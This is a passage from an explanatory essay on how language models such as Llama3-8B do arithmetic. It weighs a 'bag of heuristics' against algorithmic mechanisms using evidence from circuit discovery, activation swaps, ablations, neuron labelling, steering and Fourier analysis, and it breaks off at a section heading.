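If a model has one procedure for subtraction, the components that solve 226 − 68 should also solve 941 − 357. With a bag of heuristics, different problems should depend on different, partly overlapping sets of neurons. Researchers can test this by finding a circuit for one group of problems and measuring its faithfulness on another.

Finding a single faithful circuit for a whole arithmetic task would not rule out heuristics. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) applied a standard circuit-finding method to a dataset that was half addition and half questions about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method returned one circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. But the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, worse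 than ablating every component, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The method had merged two mechanisms, and the merged circuit's faithfulness scores did not reveal this. It could merge several sets of arithmetic heuristics in the same way.

The opposite mistake is to treat different circuits as different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, varying only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but they worked on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on the same kind of input produced different circuits. As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow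 two separate rules, and their tests detected the difference.

For arithmetic, the evidence has to come from transfer between groups of problems. Rai and colleagues tested this on variants of addition in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In three of the five pairs of variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In the remaining two pairs, only one of the circuits did. This is mild evidence for shared components, but at a coarse scale, because the circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers. Two problems can use the same layer while depending on different neurons inside it.

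Neuron-level differences between problems wouldn't be conclusive either, because a column procedure has parts that handle borrowing, and these matter only in problems that need a borrow. The differences would support heuristics only if they followed surface patterns that the steps of the proposed procedure don't explain.

### Swapping one intermediate value

The variable swap tests a procedure's intermediate values directly. The units column produces a carry in 18 + 56 = 74 but not in 42 + 35 = 77. To test whether a certain location in the network holds that carry, a researcher copies the activation there from the run on 18 + 56 into the run on 42 + 35. If the location does hold the carry, the units should stay at 7 and the tens should become 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the model should answer 87.

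Any other answer fails the test, and some failures are informative:

| Answer after the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 87 | The location holds the carry and nothing else that affects the answer |
| 84 | The swap moved the whole units column, with its last digit 4 as well as its carry |
| 77 | The model does not use this location for the carry, or has a copy elsewhere |
| 74 | The swap moved the whole answer |

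Heuristics give no reason to expect 87. If many separate rules respond to different digit patterns, copying some of their activations should leave the answer at 77, move it towards 74, or produce something in between. Such rules could produce 87 once by luck, but they could not produce the exact predicted answer over thousands of different pairs.

Geiger and colleagues built a general theory around such swaps, which they call interchange interventions. Their example is a network that adds three digits, perhaps by first adding two of them and then adding the third to that sum. If the first sum in 1 + 2 + 3 comes from 4 + 5 + 6 instead, the procedure gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and the network should too. In general, for a procedure C with an intermediate value S, and a network N with a location L that supposedly holds S, the requirement is

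C(a, with S taken from a′) = N(a, with L taken from a′)

for every pair of inputs a and a′. With three digits there are 1,000 inputs and so a million pairs. If the equation holds for all of them, and a similar one holds for every other intermediate value, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network: each intervention on the procedure has a counterpart in the network with the same result. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present a generalised version of this theory as the foundation for mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

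Real networks rarely give the predicted answer on every swap, so researchers report the percentage of swaps that do. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small network that takes two true-or-false inputs. The network is right on all four possible inputs, but six of its 32 swaps give the wrong output, so it scores 81.25 per cent. The percentage can make a hypothesis look better supported than it is. If both problems have a carry, the swap should change nothing, so even a location that has no effect on the output passes. In their study of BERT, Geiger and colleagues therefore singled out the pairs in which the swap should change the output.

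An intermediate score may also hide a heuristic. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, to evaluate statements of the form "(A and B) or C". At one location, swaps of the final truth value succeeded about 78 per cent of the time. They then sorted the inputs into groups within which nearly all swaps worked. In one group, "A and B" was almost always false, so the whole statement was true exactly when C was. On those inputs, a location that represented only C could appear to represent the full answer. A rule that works for one range of numbers could raise an arithmetic score in the same way, so it matters which swaps fail as well as how many.

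A more fundamental criticism is that the function researchers use to find the location can, if its form is unrestricted, itself perform the computation they attribute to the network. An intermediate value need not sit in particular neurons, so researchers usually train this function, called an alignment map, to pick out the relevant part of the activations. The map is normally linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without such a restriction, some map will match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. Their proof relies on assumptions they consider reasonable, one of which is that every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all the inputs.

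Their experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. With flexible non-linear maps, they got perfect swap scores on a language task from Pythia models that had random weights and could not do the task. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but it may not be possible to learn that map from limited data, and one of the algorithms they tried on a smaller network never scored much above 50 per cent. A swap score still means little without a limit on the map and a comparison with an untrained network. Even using a linear map requires assuming that the network stores the value linearly, which may be false.

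*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation, and notes that the all-or-nothing definition of causal abstraction handles partial explanations badly. For arithmetic, a successful carry swap would show that the model has and uses a carry, but not that a single procedure computes the rest of the answer, since the carry could feed into heuristics that choose the final digits.

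Failed swaps are harder to interpret. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who test the wrong alignments can miss a causal structure. When strict carry swaps mostly failed in Olmo-3, Dalton listed several possible reasons, including that the carry might be spread over many components, that it might be represented non-linearly, that the swaps might have targeted the wrong location, and that the model might not use carries in the assumed form. The results could not distinguish between these reasons.

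### Replacing components with a formula

If a formula correctly describes what some neurons compute, replacing their activations with the formula's values should not lower the model's accuracy, and it didn't in Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network. If the neurons follow many unrelated rules, a single formula should miss much of what they contribute, and accuracy should fall.

*Causal Scrubbing*, a method that the AI safety group Redwood Research published in 2022, tests such claims without a formula for the activations. Suppose the claim is that an attention head passes on only whether the units column produces a carry. Both 47 + 38 and 16 + 25 produce that carry, so replacing the head's activation in the first problem with its activation from the second should leave the answer at 85. The method simultaneously makes every replacement that the claim allows. Where the claim treats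 a component as irrelevant, the method inserts that component's activation from a random input. The score is the share of the model's performance that remains.

More detailed hypotheses usually score lower. Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. A hypothesis that named three important heads and described how two of them worked recovered 88 per cent of performance. Adding a description of the third reduced this to 72 per cent. A vague hypothesis can score well because it allows few replacements, so two scores are comparable only if the hypotheses are about equally specific.

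A high score can also have other explanations. If every test problem with a carry happens to have an answer above 100, a component that detects large answers will look like a carry detector. A formula can also supply the answer itself. Overwriting the last layers with activations computed from the true value of 226 − 68 would produce 158 regardless of how the model normally works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that an analysis can identify a real computation without showing whether it is sufficient or only one of several that jointly produce the behaviour.

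It is unclear how low a score has to be to refute a procedure. One of the Redwood researchers later regretted thinking they knew how to interpret the numbers. Buck Shlegeris, who was also on the team and may be the same person, doubted in a retrospective comment that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy model. If he is right, a poor score for a proposed algorithm in a large language model is weak evidence for heuristics, because a heuristic account might score just as poorly. The fair comparison is to replace the same neurons with idealised versions of the proposed rules and see which account recovers more.

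### Removing the heuristics

If a dedicated mechanism produces the answers and the heuristics are a by-product, a model should still answer correctly without the heuristic neurons. If the heuristics produce the answers, its accuracy should collapse, and removing the neurons for one rule should mainly harm the problems that rule covers. For example, removing neurons that respond to even first numbers should harm 226 − 68 more than 227 − 68. The experiment needs a control in which researchers remove the same number of important neurons that belong to other rules, since removing enough of any network will break it.

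Nikankin and colleagues ran this experiment and found that accuracy dropped, which rules out the simplest version of the by-product account. But it doesn't rule out a dedicated mechanism, because the parts of a mechanism can look like heuristics when viewed one at a time. If a network stored numbers on a dial with ten positions, one of its neurons could respond most strongly to sums ending in 5. A researcher would reasonably classify that neuron as a last-digit rule, and removing it would lower accuracy on those sums, even though it was part of a Clock.

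If the model stayed accurate after researchers removed the rules, the result would also be ambiguous, because they may have missed some rules or backup components may have taken over. It would point to a separate mechanism only if the removal was nearly complete, and the surviving components would still need to pass the other tests.

### Where the errors fall

A faulty procedure should fail at a particular step. If a model sometimes drops the carry from the units column, it should sometimes answer 75 instead of 85 for 47 + 38, but not for 42 + 43, which has the same answer and no carry. Rules that depend only on the size or last digit of the answer apply equally to both problems, so they would not produce this difference. Comparing matched pairs like this one is more informative than counting errors of exactly 10.

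Nikankin and colleagues tested two explanations of how heuristics could lead to errors, using 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from Llama3-8B. If the model fails because it has too few rules for a problem, the incorrectly answered problems should match fewer heuristic neurons, but on average they matched more. If it fails because the rules have too weak an effect, the neurons should add less to the correct answer's logit on those problems, and they did add slightly less. These results give the heuristics account modest support at best, because one prediction failed and a poorly executed procedure could also add less to the correct answer's logit.

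Error patterns can't rule out a mixture of methods. A model might use a reliable procedure for the last digit and heuristics for the rest, and its errors would then show patterns of both. If a model makes almost no errors on the tested range, there are too few to analyse.

### Can any result refute a heuristics account?

All of these tests face a serious objection, because enough rules can reproduce any algorithm on a finite range of numbers. The 339 remainder rules reproduce subtraction exactly, and one rule per problem would reproduce any behaviour. A defender of heuristics can therefore explain every result by adding rules, but then no result supports the heuristics account. If the model succeeds on unfamiliar numbers, the defender can say it must have learned rules about remainders. If a swap produces 87, they can say some rules must respond to a carry. If accuracy survives the removal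 of the known heuristics, they can say there must be unknown ones.

The objection applies to individual neurons too, because with a long enough list of heuristic types, almost any neuron would match one. Nikankin and colleagues defined their types after looking at the neurons' activation patterns, and they acknowledge that human bias shaped the definitions. They assigned a neuron to a heuristic if the overlap between the problems that activated it and the problems the heuristic covers met a threshold of 0.6, and they classified 91 per cent of the most important neurons this way.

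Sutter and colleagues showed that accounts based on algorithms have the same weakness, because almost any algorithm fits when the alignment map is unrestricted. For both kinds of account, the remedy is to limit what researchers may adjust after seeing the results.

A test of the heuristics account should fix the types of rule in advance. Researchers could define them on one set of neurons, then count how many neurons in a fresh set match. Repeating the count on scrambled activation patterns would show how many matches to expect by chance. The 91 per cent figure would be far more persuasive with that baseline.

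The rules should also predict which neurons matter for problems that weren't used to identify the rules. Nikankin and colleagues came close to testing this when they used only a problem's operands and correct answer to choose which neurons to remove. But they had classified the neurons using activations over the whole grid of operand pairs, so the test problems were not new. Classifying the neurons on half the grid and predicting on the other half would fix this. A stricter test would also predict which wrong answers the model could give after a rule is removed. If a model has only the three rules for 226 − 68 imagined at the start, removing the remainder rule should leave 158, 168 and 178 tied, and an answer of 163 would count against the heuristics account.

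When two explanations predict equally well, their lengths can help decide between them. Listing the 339 remainder rules takes pages, but one sentence generates them all: subtract the remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13, and find the number that matches the results. A network with exactly those rules computes three intermediate values in the same way for every problem, so it has a dedicated mechanism by the definition used here, even if its neurons look like heuristics. In a real bag of heuristics, one rule covers answers from 150 to 180, another covers even first numbers, and the shortest accurate description is nearly as long as the full list.

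Judging explanations by length has problems too. Length depends on the vocabulary, since the Clock is short only if cosines are allowed. Sutter and colleagues also see no principled way to trade an explanation's complexity against its accuracy, a problem they trace to earlier disputes about probes. Comparing lengths therefore works best between explanations that match the network equally well, including its errors and its responses to interventions. If they had to match only its correct answers, the shortest explanation of subtraction would always be "a − b", whatever the network computes.

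## What is the evidence that language models use heuristics?

The evidence comes mainly from the study by Nikankin and colleagues and later papers that reuse its methods. That study built on earlier work that had found where a language model does arithmetic, but not how. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, gave GPT-J questions such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" and patched activations between pairs of questions. Patching had strong effects in the first MLP layer at the positions of the two numbers, and in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLP layers around layer 20 at the final position.

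Stolfo and colleagues then paired questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, to separate components that carry the operands from components that carry the answer. Since only the operands differ, patching a component should have an effect only if it carries them. The late MLP layers lost most of their effect in this test, while the attention layers kept theirs. This suggests that attention brings the operands to the final position, where the MLP layers produce the answer.

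The result held in three other models. Stolfo and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on problems with three numbers until it got about 40 per cent of them right, and the effect of the late MLP layers emerged with the training. This links the layers to the ability to solve these problems, but their location alone does not favour any one explanation, because a column procedure, a Clock and a bag of heuristics would all have to produce the answer somewhere.

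### From layers to neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B in most detail and repeated their main experiments on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used problems such as "226 − 68 =", without worked examples, for addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division (where 45 ÷ 4 is 11). For each operator, they used 100 problems to find the circuit and another 100 to test it. The model answered all of these problems correctly, which limits what researchers can learn from the circuit about the model's failures.

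The circuit's average faithfulness was 0.96. Six attention heads were enough for each operator except multiplication, with scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while multiplication needed 20 heads and reached 0.90.

Three attention heads are common to all four operators. One copies the first number to the final position, one copies the operator, and one copies the second number. Nikankin and colleagues tested whether these copies also contain information from other tokens by cutting off all earlier attention to the copied positions. Performance did not change, so each copy seems to describe a single token. The model therefore probably combines 226 with 68 at the final position, where probes can read the answer from layer 16 onward.

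Nikankin and colleagues then patched the neurons in those later layers one at a time and ranked them by effect. Faithfulness was high when they kept only the top 200 neurons in each layer, about 1.5 per cent, and mean-ablated the rest. Over 16 layers, this gives 3,200 neurons for each operator. For a pair of operators, on average 54 per cent of the neurons that either one uses are used by both. Because the sets differ, they treat the circuit as four circuits at this level of detail.

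### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

In Llama3-8B, the first MLP layer adds information about each number separately. One of its neurons is active for numbers above 100, another for numbers ending in 8, and another for numbers near 17 or 170. So 226 should activate the first of these neurons, and 68 should activate the second. The attention heads then copy this information to the final position.

Neuron 12439 in layer 24 is most active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the logits of numbers in that range. On a subtraction problem whose answer is 158, other neurons respond to other features, such as the first number being even. Each neuron that promotes answers adds a little to the logit of 158, and Nikankin and colleagues propose that these small additions together give 158 the highest logit.

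A direct heuristic is a neuron whose activation depends on both numbers and whose output vector favours the matching answers. One such neuron, in layer 30, is active on subtraction problems with two identical numbers and favours "0". Another in the same layer is active on multiplication problems in which either number is a multiple of 13. The ten numbers it favours most, including 364, 585 and 975, are all multiples of 13.

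An indirect heuristic responds to only one of the numbers in the problem, and its output vector often has no visible relation to the answer. For example, a subtraction neuron in layer 16 responds to an 8 in a particular place in the second number, but the numbers its output vector promotes most include 369, 271 and 761. Nikankin and colleagues infer from the activations and output vectors of such neurons that they supply information to later layers. This is plausible, but the researchers do not trace which later neurons use it.

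### Matching neurons to rules

After looking through many activation patterns, Nikankin and colleagues defined five types of rule.

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | One of the numbers, or the answer, lies in a certain interval | Answer from 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | One of the numbers, or the answer, leaves a certain remainder | First number even |
| Pattern | One of the numbers, or the answer, has certain digits in certain places | Answer with 6 in the tens place |
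| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | 68 − 68 |
| Multi-result (division only) | The answer is one of two to four unrelated values | Answer 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

An algorithm then compared every important neuron with every rule. For a subtraction neuron and the rule "answer from 150 to 180", it works like this:

1. Record the neuron's activation on every subtraction problem in the range, 45,451 in all.
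2. For a direct heuristic, multiply each activation by the score that the neuron's output vector gives to the correct answer.
3. Count the problems that the rule covers. There are 4,216 with an answer from 150 to 180.
4. Take the 4,216 problems with the highest values from step 2, and find the share of them that the rule covers.
5. If the share is at least 0.6, which here means 2,530 problems, assign the rule to the neuron.

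Nikankin and colleagues had no known cases for calibrating the threshold, so they chose 0.6 after estimating by hand how many false and missed matches different values produced. With this threshold, 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operator matched at least one rule, and one neuron can match several.

A match is stronger evidence for some rules than for others. A neuron with no relation to a rule should score about as high as the share of problems that the rule covers. For answers from 150 to 180 that share is 9 per cent, so a score of 60 per cent is strong evidence. But half of all subtraction problems have an even first number, and a neuron needs only a slight preference for them to raise its score from 50 to 60 per cent. The list of rules is also long, with 83 different remainders, such as 2 on division by 5, that can each apply to the first number, the second number or the answer.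 The figure of 91 per cent includes both strong and weak matches.

Two later studies show how much the percentage depends on the list of rules and the neurons tested. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, used only 30 rules, one for each possible digit in the ones, tens and hundreds places of the answer. With the same threshold of 0.6, they could label just 66 of the 320 most important addition neurons in Llama3-8B. This doesn't contradict the earlier figure, since their list had no ranges and no rules about the operands. Naganna and colleagues applied the full method to neurons in the same model that were important in several formats. For multiplication, all 733 neurons received a label, so we learn little about any particular neuron from the fact that it received one.

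The unlabelled neurons are also a problem. Nikankin and colleagues inspected them by hand and found no clear patterns, but suggested that they might still belong to the bag of heuristics in ways researchers don't yet understand. They would prefer a method that finds the rules without human judgement. Until one exists, unlabelled neurons should count as unexplained rather than as probable heuristics.

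### Removing the neurons

Labels describe when a neuron is active, so Nikankin and colleagues used ablation to test whether the model depends on it. In one experiment, they set all the neurons for one rule at a time to zero, then tested the model on 100 problems that the rule covers and 100 that it does not. Accuracy on the covered problems fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points. For most rules, accuracy fell less on the problems that the rule does not cover.

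A bag of heuristics should produce this kind of partial, concentrated loss. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why about two thirds of the answers remained correct. First, each problem satisfies several rules, so the remaining rules still favour the correct answer. Second, many neurons apply their rule unreliably. For example, a neuron that is active for most even first numbers may stay inactive on some problems that begin with 226.

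The other experiment selected neurons by the rules that a single problem satisfies. For 226 − 68, these rules include an even first number, an answer from 150 to 180 and an answer with 5 in the tens place. The researchers removed the neurons that matched such rules best, up to a fixed number, and compared the effect with removing equally many neurons whose rules the problem does not satisfy. Removing the matching neurons lowered accuracy far more in all four models, and the effect was stronger in Llama3-70B than in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-J.

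Part of this effect follows from how the researchers chose the neurons. For direct heuristics, step 2 of the matching procedure scores a neuron by how much it adds to the correct answer's logit. Removing the highest-scoring neurons removes some of the largest contributions to that answer, which should also impair a model that uses the Clock. The comparison neurons belong to rules about other problems and may contribute almost nothing to this one.

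The experiments show that the labelled neurons produce much of the answer, and that their contributions are regular enough to predict from simple descriptions. But neither experiment tests whether the rules are independent of one another. Independence would distinguish a bag of heuristics from a mechanism whose parts have simple descriptions.

### Accuracy and errors in the four models

The replication across models is less broad than it sounds, because two of the four are poor at arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues report these accuracies for problems with operands from 0 to 300 and a single-token answer:

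| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Even the division scores of the two weaker models overstate their ability, since half of the whole-number division problems have the answer 0. The subtraction results for Pythia-6.9B concern the 4 per cent of problems that it gets right, and an exact subtraction procedure would be surprising in a model that fails 96 per cent of the time. The two Llama models are the informative cases, but they belong to one family and tokenize numbers the same way.

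Nikankin and colleagues ran two tests on the errors of Llama3-8B, and the results gave their account mixed support. The problems that the model failed matched more heuristic neurons than those it solved, which counts against the account, but these neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's logit, which fits it. Neither test measures support for the wrong answer that the model gave. If the model answers 168 to 226 − 68, a bag of heuristics should contain many neurons that favour 168. The researchers could have added up those neurons' contributions and compared the total with that for the correct answer, 158, but they report only the total for the correct answer. Comparing the two totals would be a more demanding test, because the account would have to explain why the model gave that wrong answer rather than any other.

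### Whether another mechanism came first

A model might learn heuristics early in training and replace them later, or use some other mechanism before it comes to rely on heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues could look for such a change in Pythia because its developers published copies of the model from throughout its training. They analysed Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 training steps, starting with the copy from step 23,000, the earliest they considered good at arithmetic, and ending with the final copy, from step 143,000.

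The final set of heuristic neurons formed gradually during training. At each stage the model also had heuristic neurons that later lost their role, but those that lasted to the end accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the heuristics' contribution. Removing neurons that matched a problem's rules lowered accuracy at every stage, and removing 25 per layer brought it close to zero. Nikankin and colleagues conclude from these results that a separate algorithmic mechanism is "unlikely".

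The results are good evidence against a sudden switch between step 23,000 and the end of training. They cannot show how the first arithmetic skills arose, because the analysis begins after the model had acquired them. The analysis would also miss a mechanism that was present but had little influence on the answers, like the partly formed Clock in the modular addition network before its accuracy on unseen problems rose. Pythia-6.9B was still poor at arithmetic at the end of training, so it may have developed differently from Llama3-8B, whose heuristics nobody has traced through training in this way.

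### Steering the answer

Lower accuracy alone is weak evidence for heuristics, because many kinds of damage to a network can cause it. Du and colleagues instead tried to produce particular wrong answers. They first identified the 320 neurons in Llama3-8B with the largest effects on addition. Setting these to zero cut accuracy from 92.0 to 0.3 per cent, while removing 320 random neurons left it at about 92 per cent.

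Because the threshold of 0.6 had labelled so few of these neurons, Du and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict each digit of the answer from the activations of all 320. It was more than 90 per cent accurate on new problems, and its weights showed which neurons mattered most for each digit. To change the model's answer to 120 + 16 from 136 to 137, they zeroed the 50 neurons most important for a final 6, then set the 50 most important for a final 7 to their average activation on problems whose answers end in 7.

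Over all pairs of digits, steering changed the ones digit to the chosen value in 81.4 per cent of cases and the tens digit in 68.1 per cent. It changed the hundreds digit in only 39.0 per cent, even with 100 neurons. Du and colleagues also used the method to correct 213 of 388 wrong answers, though this requires knowing the right digit in advance. Steering the ones digit worked less often in the other two Llama models, succeeding in 49.4 per cent of cases in the 3-billion-parameter model and 42.3 per cent in Llama3-70B. For subtraction in Llama3-8B, the success rate was 61.4 per cent with 150 neurons.

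The intervention is more specific evidence than an ablation because it produces an error that we would predict from the neurons' supposed roles. It confirms that small groups of neurons control individual digits of the answer. It doesn't show how the model computed those digits, because a column procedure would also need neurons at the end to output a 6 or a 7.

Changing a final 0 to a 9 worked 93.4 per cent of the time, but changing it to a 4 worked only 29.9 per cent. Du and colleagues noticed that many of the failures involved digits 4 or 5 apart. This pattern fits poorly with an independent rule for each digit, because the distance between digits should then not matter, and 9 should not behave like a neighbour of 0. The two would be neighbours if the model arranged the ten digits in a circle, and the researchers suggest a link to the proposal that language models represent numbers on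 a helix. The pattern has exceptions, such as changing a final 2 to a 7, which worked 83.8 per cent of the time.

### Equations, code and word problems

If the heuristic neurons responded only to how an equation is written, a model would need other neurons for the same calculation in a word problem or in code. Accuracy does depend on the format. Naganna and colleagues report that Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest of the three models they tested, solved 21 per cent of multiplication problems when they were written as equations, 48 per cent as word problems and 73 per cent as Python code.

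They ranked the neurons separately for each format. The overlap between formats was greatest when they kept only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank as they added less important ones, which suggests a shared core with format-specific neurons around it. In Llama-3-8B, keeping only the shared neurons in the late layers preserved nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction once the circuits had 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed that performance.

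Naganna and colleagues then studied problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. When the model got a sum right as code but wrong as an equation, for example, they copied the activations of the shared neurons at the final position from the successful run into the failed one. With circuits of about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions. It also corrected 80 to 85 per cent of failed multiplications. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

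They conclude that most failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from the use of a different circuit. The first half of that conclusion needs care because the experiment does not locate the original fault. In a successful run, the late neurons already favour the correct answer, so copying their activations into the failed run may simply transfer the finished answer. The experiment shows that the same neurons can write the answer in each format, but the fault could lie earlier, for example where attention has to find the two numbers in a longer text.

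The shared neurons also give reason to doubt the labels. Naganna and colleagues classified each of these neurons separately in all three formats. On average, only 30.6 per cent received exactly the same labels each time. The figure was 53.9 per cent for addition and 20 to 25 per cent for the other operators. Randomly shuffling the labels would give 1 to 5 per cent, so the agreement is above chance but far from complete.

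Exact agreement is a strict standard, because a neuron can have several labels and a single difference counts as a failure. A score that counts partial overlap (the labels that two formats share, divided by all the labels found in either) averaged 0.75. But this score overstates the agreement. For multiplication it was 0.76, but neurons had so many labels that shuffling them still gave 0.57. The labels also cover broad families, so a neuron that was active for answers from 150 to 180 in equations and from 400 to 430 in code would be labeled "result range" in both.

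Some of the disagreement may come from the threshold, since a neuron that scores 0.61 for a rule in one format and 0.59 in another loses the label in the second. Or the neurons may do somewhat different work in different formats. Comparing the underlying scores instead of the labels would help separate these explanations. For now, researchers have better evidence about which neurons are important than about which rules those neurons follow.

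### Whether arithmetic shares circuits with language

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) extended the comparison beyond the Llama family by giving ten tasks to five open models: three Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For each task, they kept the 2.5 per cent of connections with the largest estimated effects, then tested how well the resulting circuit performed on the other tasks.

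Arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in number words used similar circuits, in line with the findings of Naganna and colleagues. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for problems such as "2 * 1 + 3" had a faithfulness of 0.58 on its own task and 0.48 on the same problems in words. Its faithfulness was −0.01 on a task that requires choosing between "he" and "she". Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely separate. This is another reason not to say that these models lack an arithmetic circuit.

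In one of their tasks, the model has to choose which term to calculate first in an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5", without giving the result. A model that followed the order of operations step by step would have to make the same choice when calculating. But in Qwen3-8B, the circuit for this task scored only 0.24 on arithmetic, no better than the circuit for making a verb agree with its subject. Kisako and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models may rely on memorisation or a bag of heuristics rather than on parsing the expression.

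This is weak support for heuristics. Naming the first term and using it in a calculation are different tasks, and a model could use different components to make the same decision in each. The arithmetic circuit in Qwen3-8B reached a faithfulness of only 0.60 on its own task, so the method left out much of what the model uses. The circuits also consist of connections between attention heads and MLP layers, which are too coarse to show individual rules.

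### How a neuron can detect a property of the answer

Most of the labels describe the answer rather than the operands. For addition in Llama-3-8B, Naganna and colleagues counted 808 labels for digit patterns in the answer, 596 for its remainder and 387 for its range, compared with 406 for properties of a single operand. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the neurons respond to surface patterns, because a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" does not contain the answer. A neuron that is active only when the answer has some property must depend on an earlier calculation or do part of the calculation itself.

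Estimating the range an answer falls in is easy because it doesn't require exact subtraction. If the residual stream represents the approximate size of each number, a neuron can compare the two and respond when the difference is large. Rough sizes are enough to suggest that 226 − 68 lies between 150 and 180.

Remainders are harder to produce with heuristics because they follow a repeating pattern that approximate sizes cannot capture. In 226 − 68 = 158, the answer has a remainder of 6 when divided by 8. Raising the first number by 1 changes the remainder to 7, and raising it by 1 again changes it to 0. To get the remainder right, the model needs the remainders of the operands, 2 for 226 and 4 for 68, and has to subtract them and add 8 if the result is negative, so 2 − 4 = −2 becomes 6. This is modular subtraction, and small networks can learn an exact procedure for modular arithmetic.

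A neuron labeled "answer leaves 6 on division by 8" may therefore be a rule of thumb itself, or it may read out the result of a small exact calculation. The matching procedure cannot distinguish these cases, because it compares only the neuron's activations and output vector with the rule. Nikankin and colleagues show that the first MLP layer supplies suitable facts about each number, such as its last digit, but they do not show how later layers combine the facts about two numbers. They accept earlier evidence that pretrained models add using periodic representations of numbers, which could supply the remainders, but they consider these representations only part of a larger mechanism.

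## Do periodic number representations amount to an algorithm?

Remainders are periodic along the number line. Parity repeats every 2 steps and the last digit every 10, so a model can represent both with waves, as the Clock network does for modular addition. Several groups have found such waves in pretrained language models, and some conclude that the models add with an algorithm rather than with heuristics.

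In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an early language model with 48 layers, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". The numbers went up to 260, and the fine-tuned model got 99.7 per cent of new questions right. To follow the calculation, they converted the residual stream after each layer into scores for possible answers, as if the network ended there. Between layers 20 and 30, the top answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

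They then used a Fourier transform to split the scores that each layer adds for the possible answers into a sum of waves. Slow waves, with periods of up to 520, raise the scores of a broad band of numbers around the answer. Fast waves, mainly with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raise the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the answer when divided by the period.

For 15 + 93 = 108, suppose waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 all peak at 108, and each adds 1 to the score there. Then 108 scores 3, while 107 scores −1 + 0.31 + 0.81 = 0.12. But 98 and 118 also score 3, because they leave the same remainders as 108 when divided by 2, 5 and 10. A slow wave breaks the tie if it is higher at 108 than at 98 or 118. It could peak at 105, for example, but a peak at 102 would favour 98, which is closer to 102 than 108 is.

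Zhou and colleagues removed the slow waves or the fast ones (those with periods of about 10 or less) from the outputs of the layers and measured the model's accuracy:

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit the proposed roles. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit. Without fast waves in the attention layers, they were off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly compute remainders. But the MLP layers can evidently supply much of the remainder information too, because removing the fast waves from both kinds of layer lowered accuracy by about 73 percentage points, far more than the 21 and 2 points lost when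 they were removed from one kind at a time.

The fast waves come from pretraining. GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on addition alone developed none. It reached 94.4 per cent accuracy, and its errors were often off by one, as we would expect from a model that estimates size well but does not track remainders. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached only 54 per cent from scratch, but when it started with a pretrained model's number vectors and random weights everywhere else, it reached 100 per cent in all five runs.

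These experiments show that the fine-tuned model needs periodic information to add, but not that it runs a single procedure. A component that raises the score of every even number and another that raises the scores of numbers near 108 would both count as heuristics by the definition used here.

### Numbers on a helix

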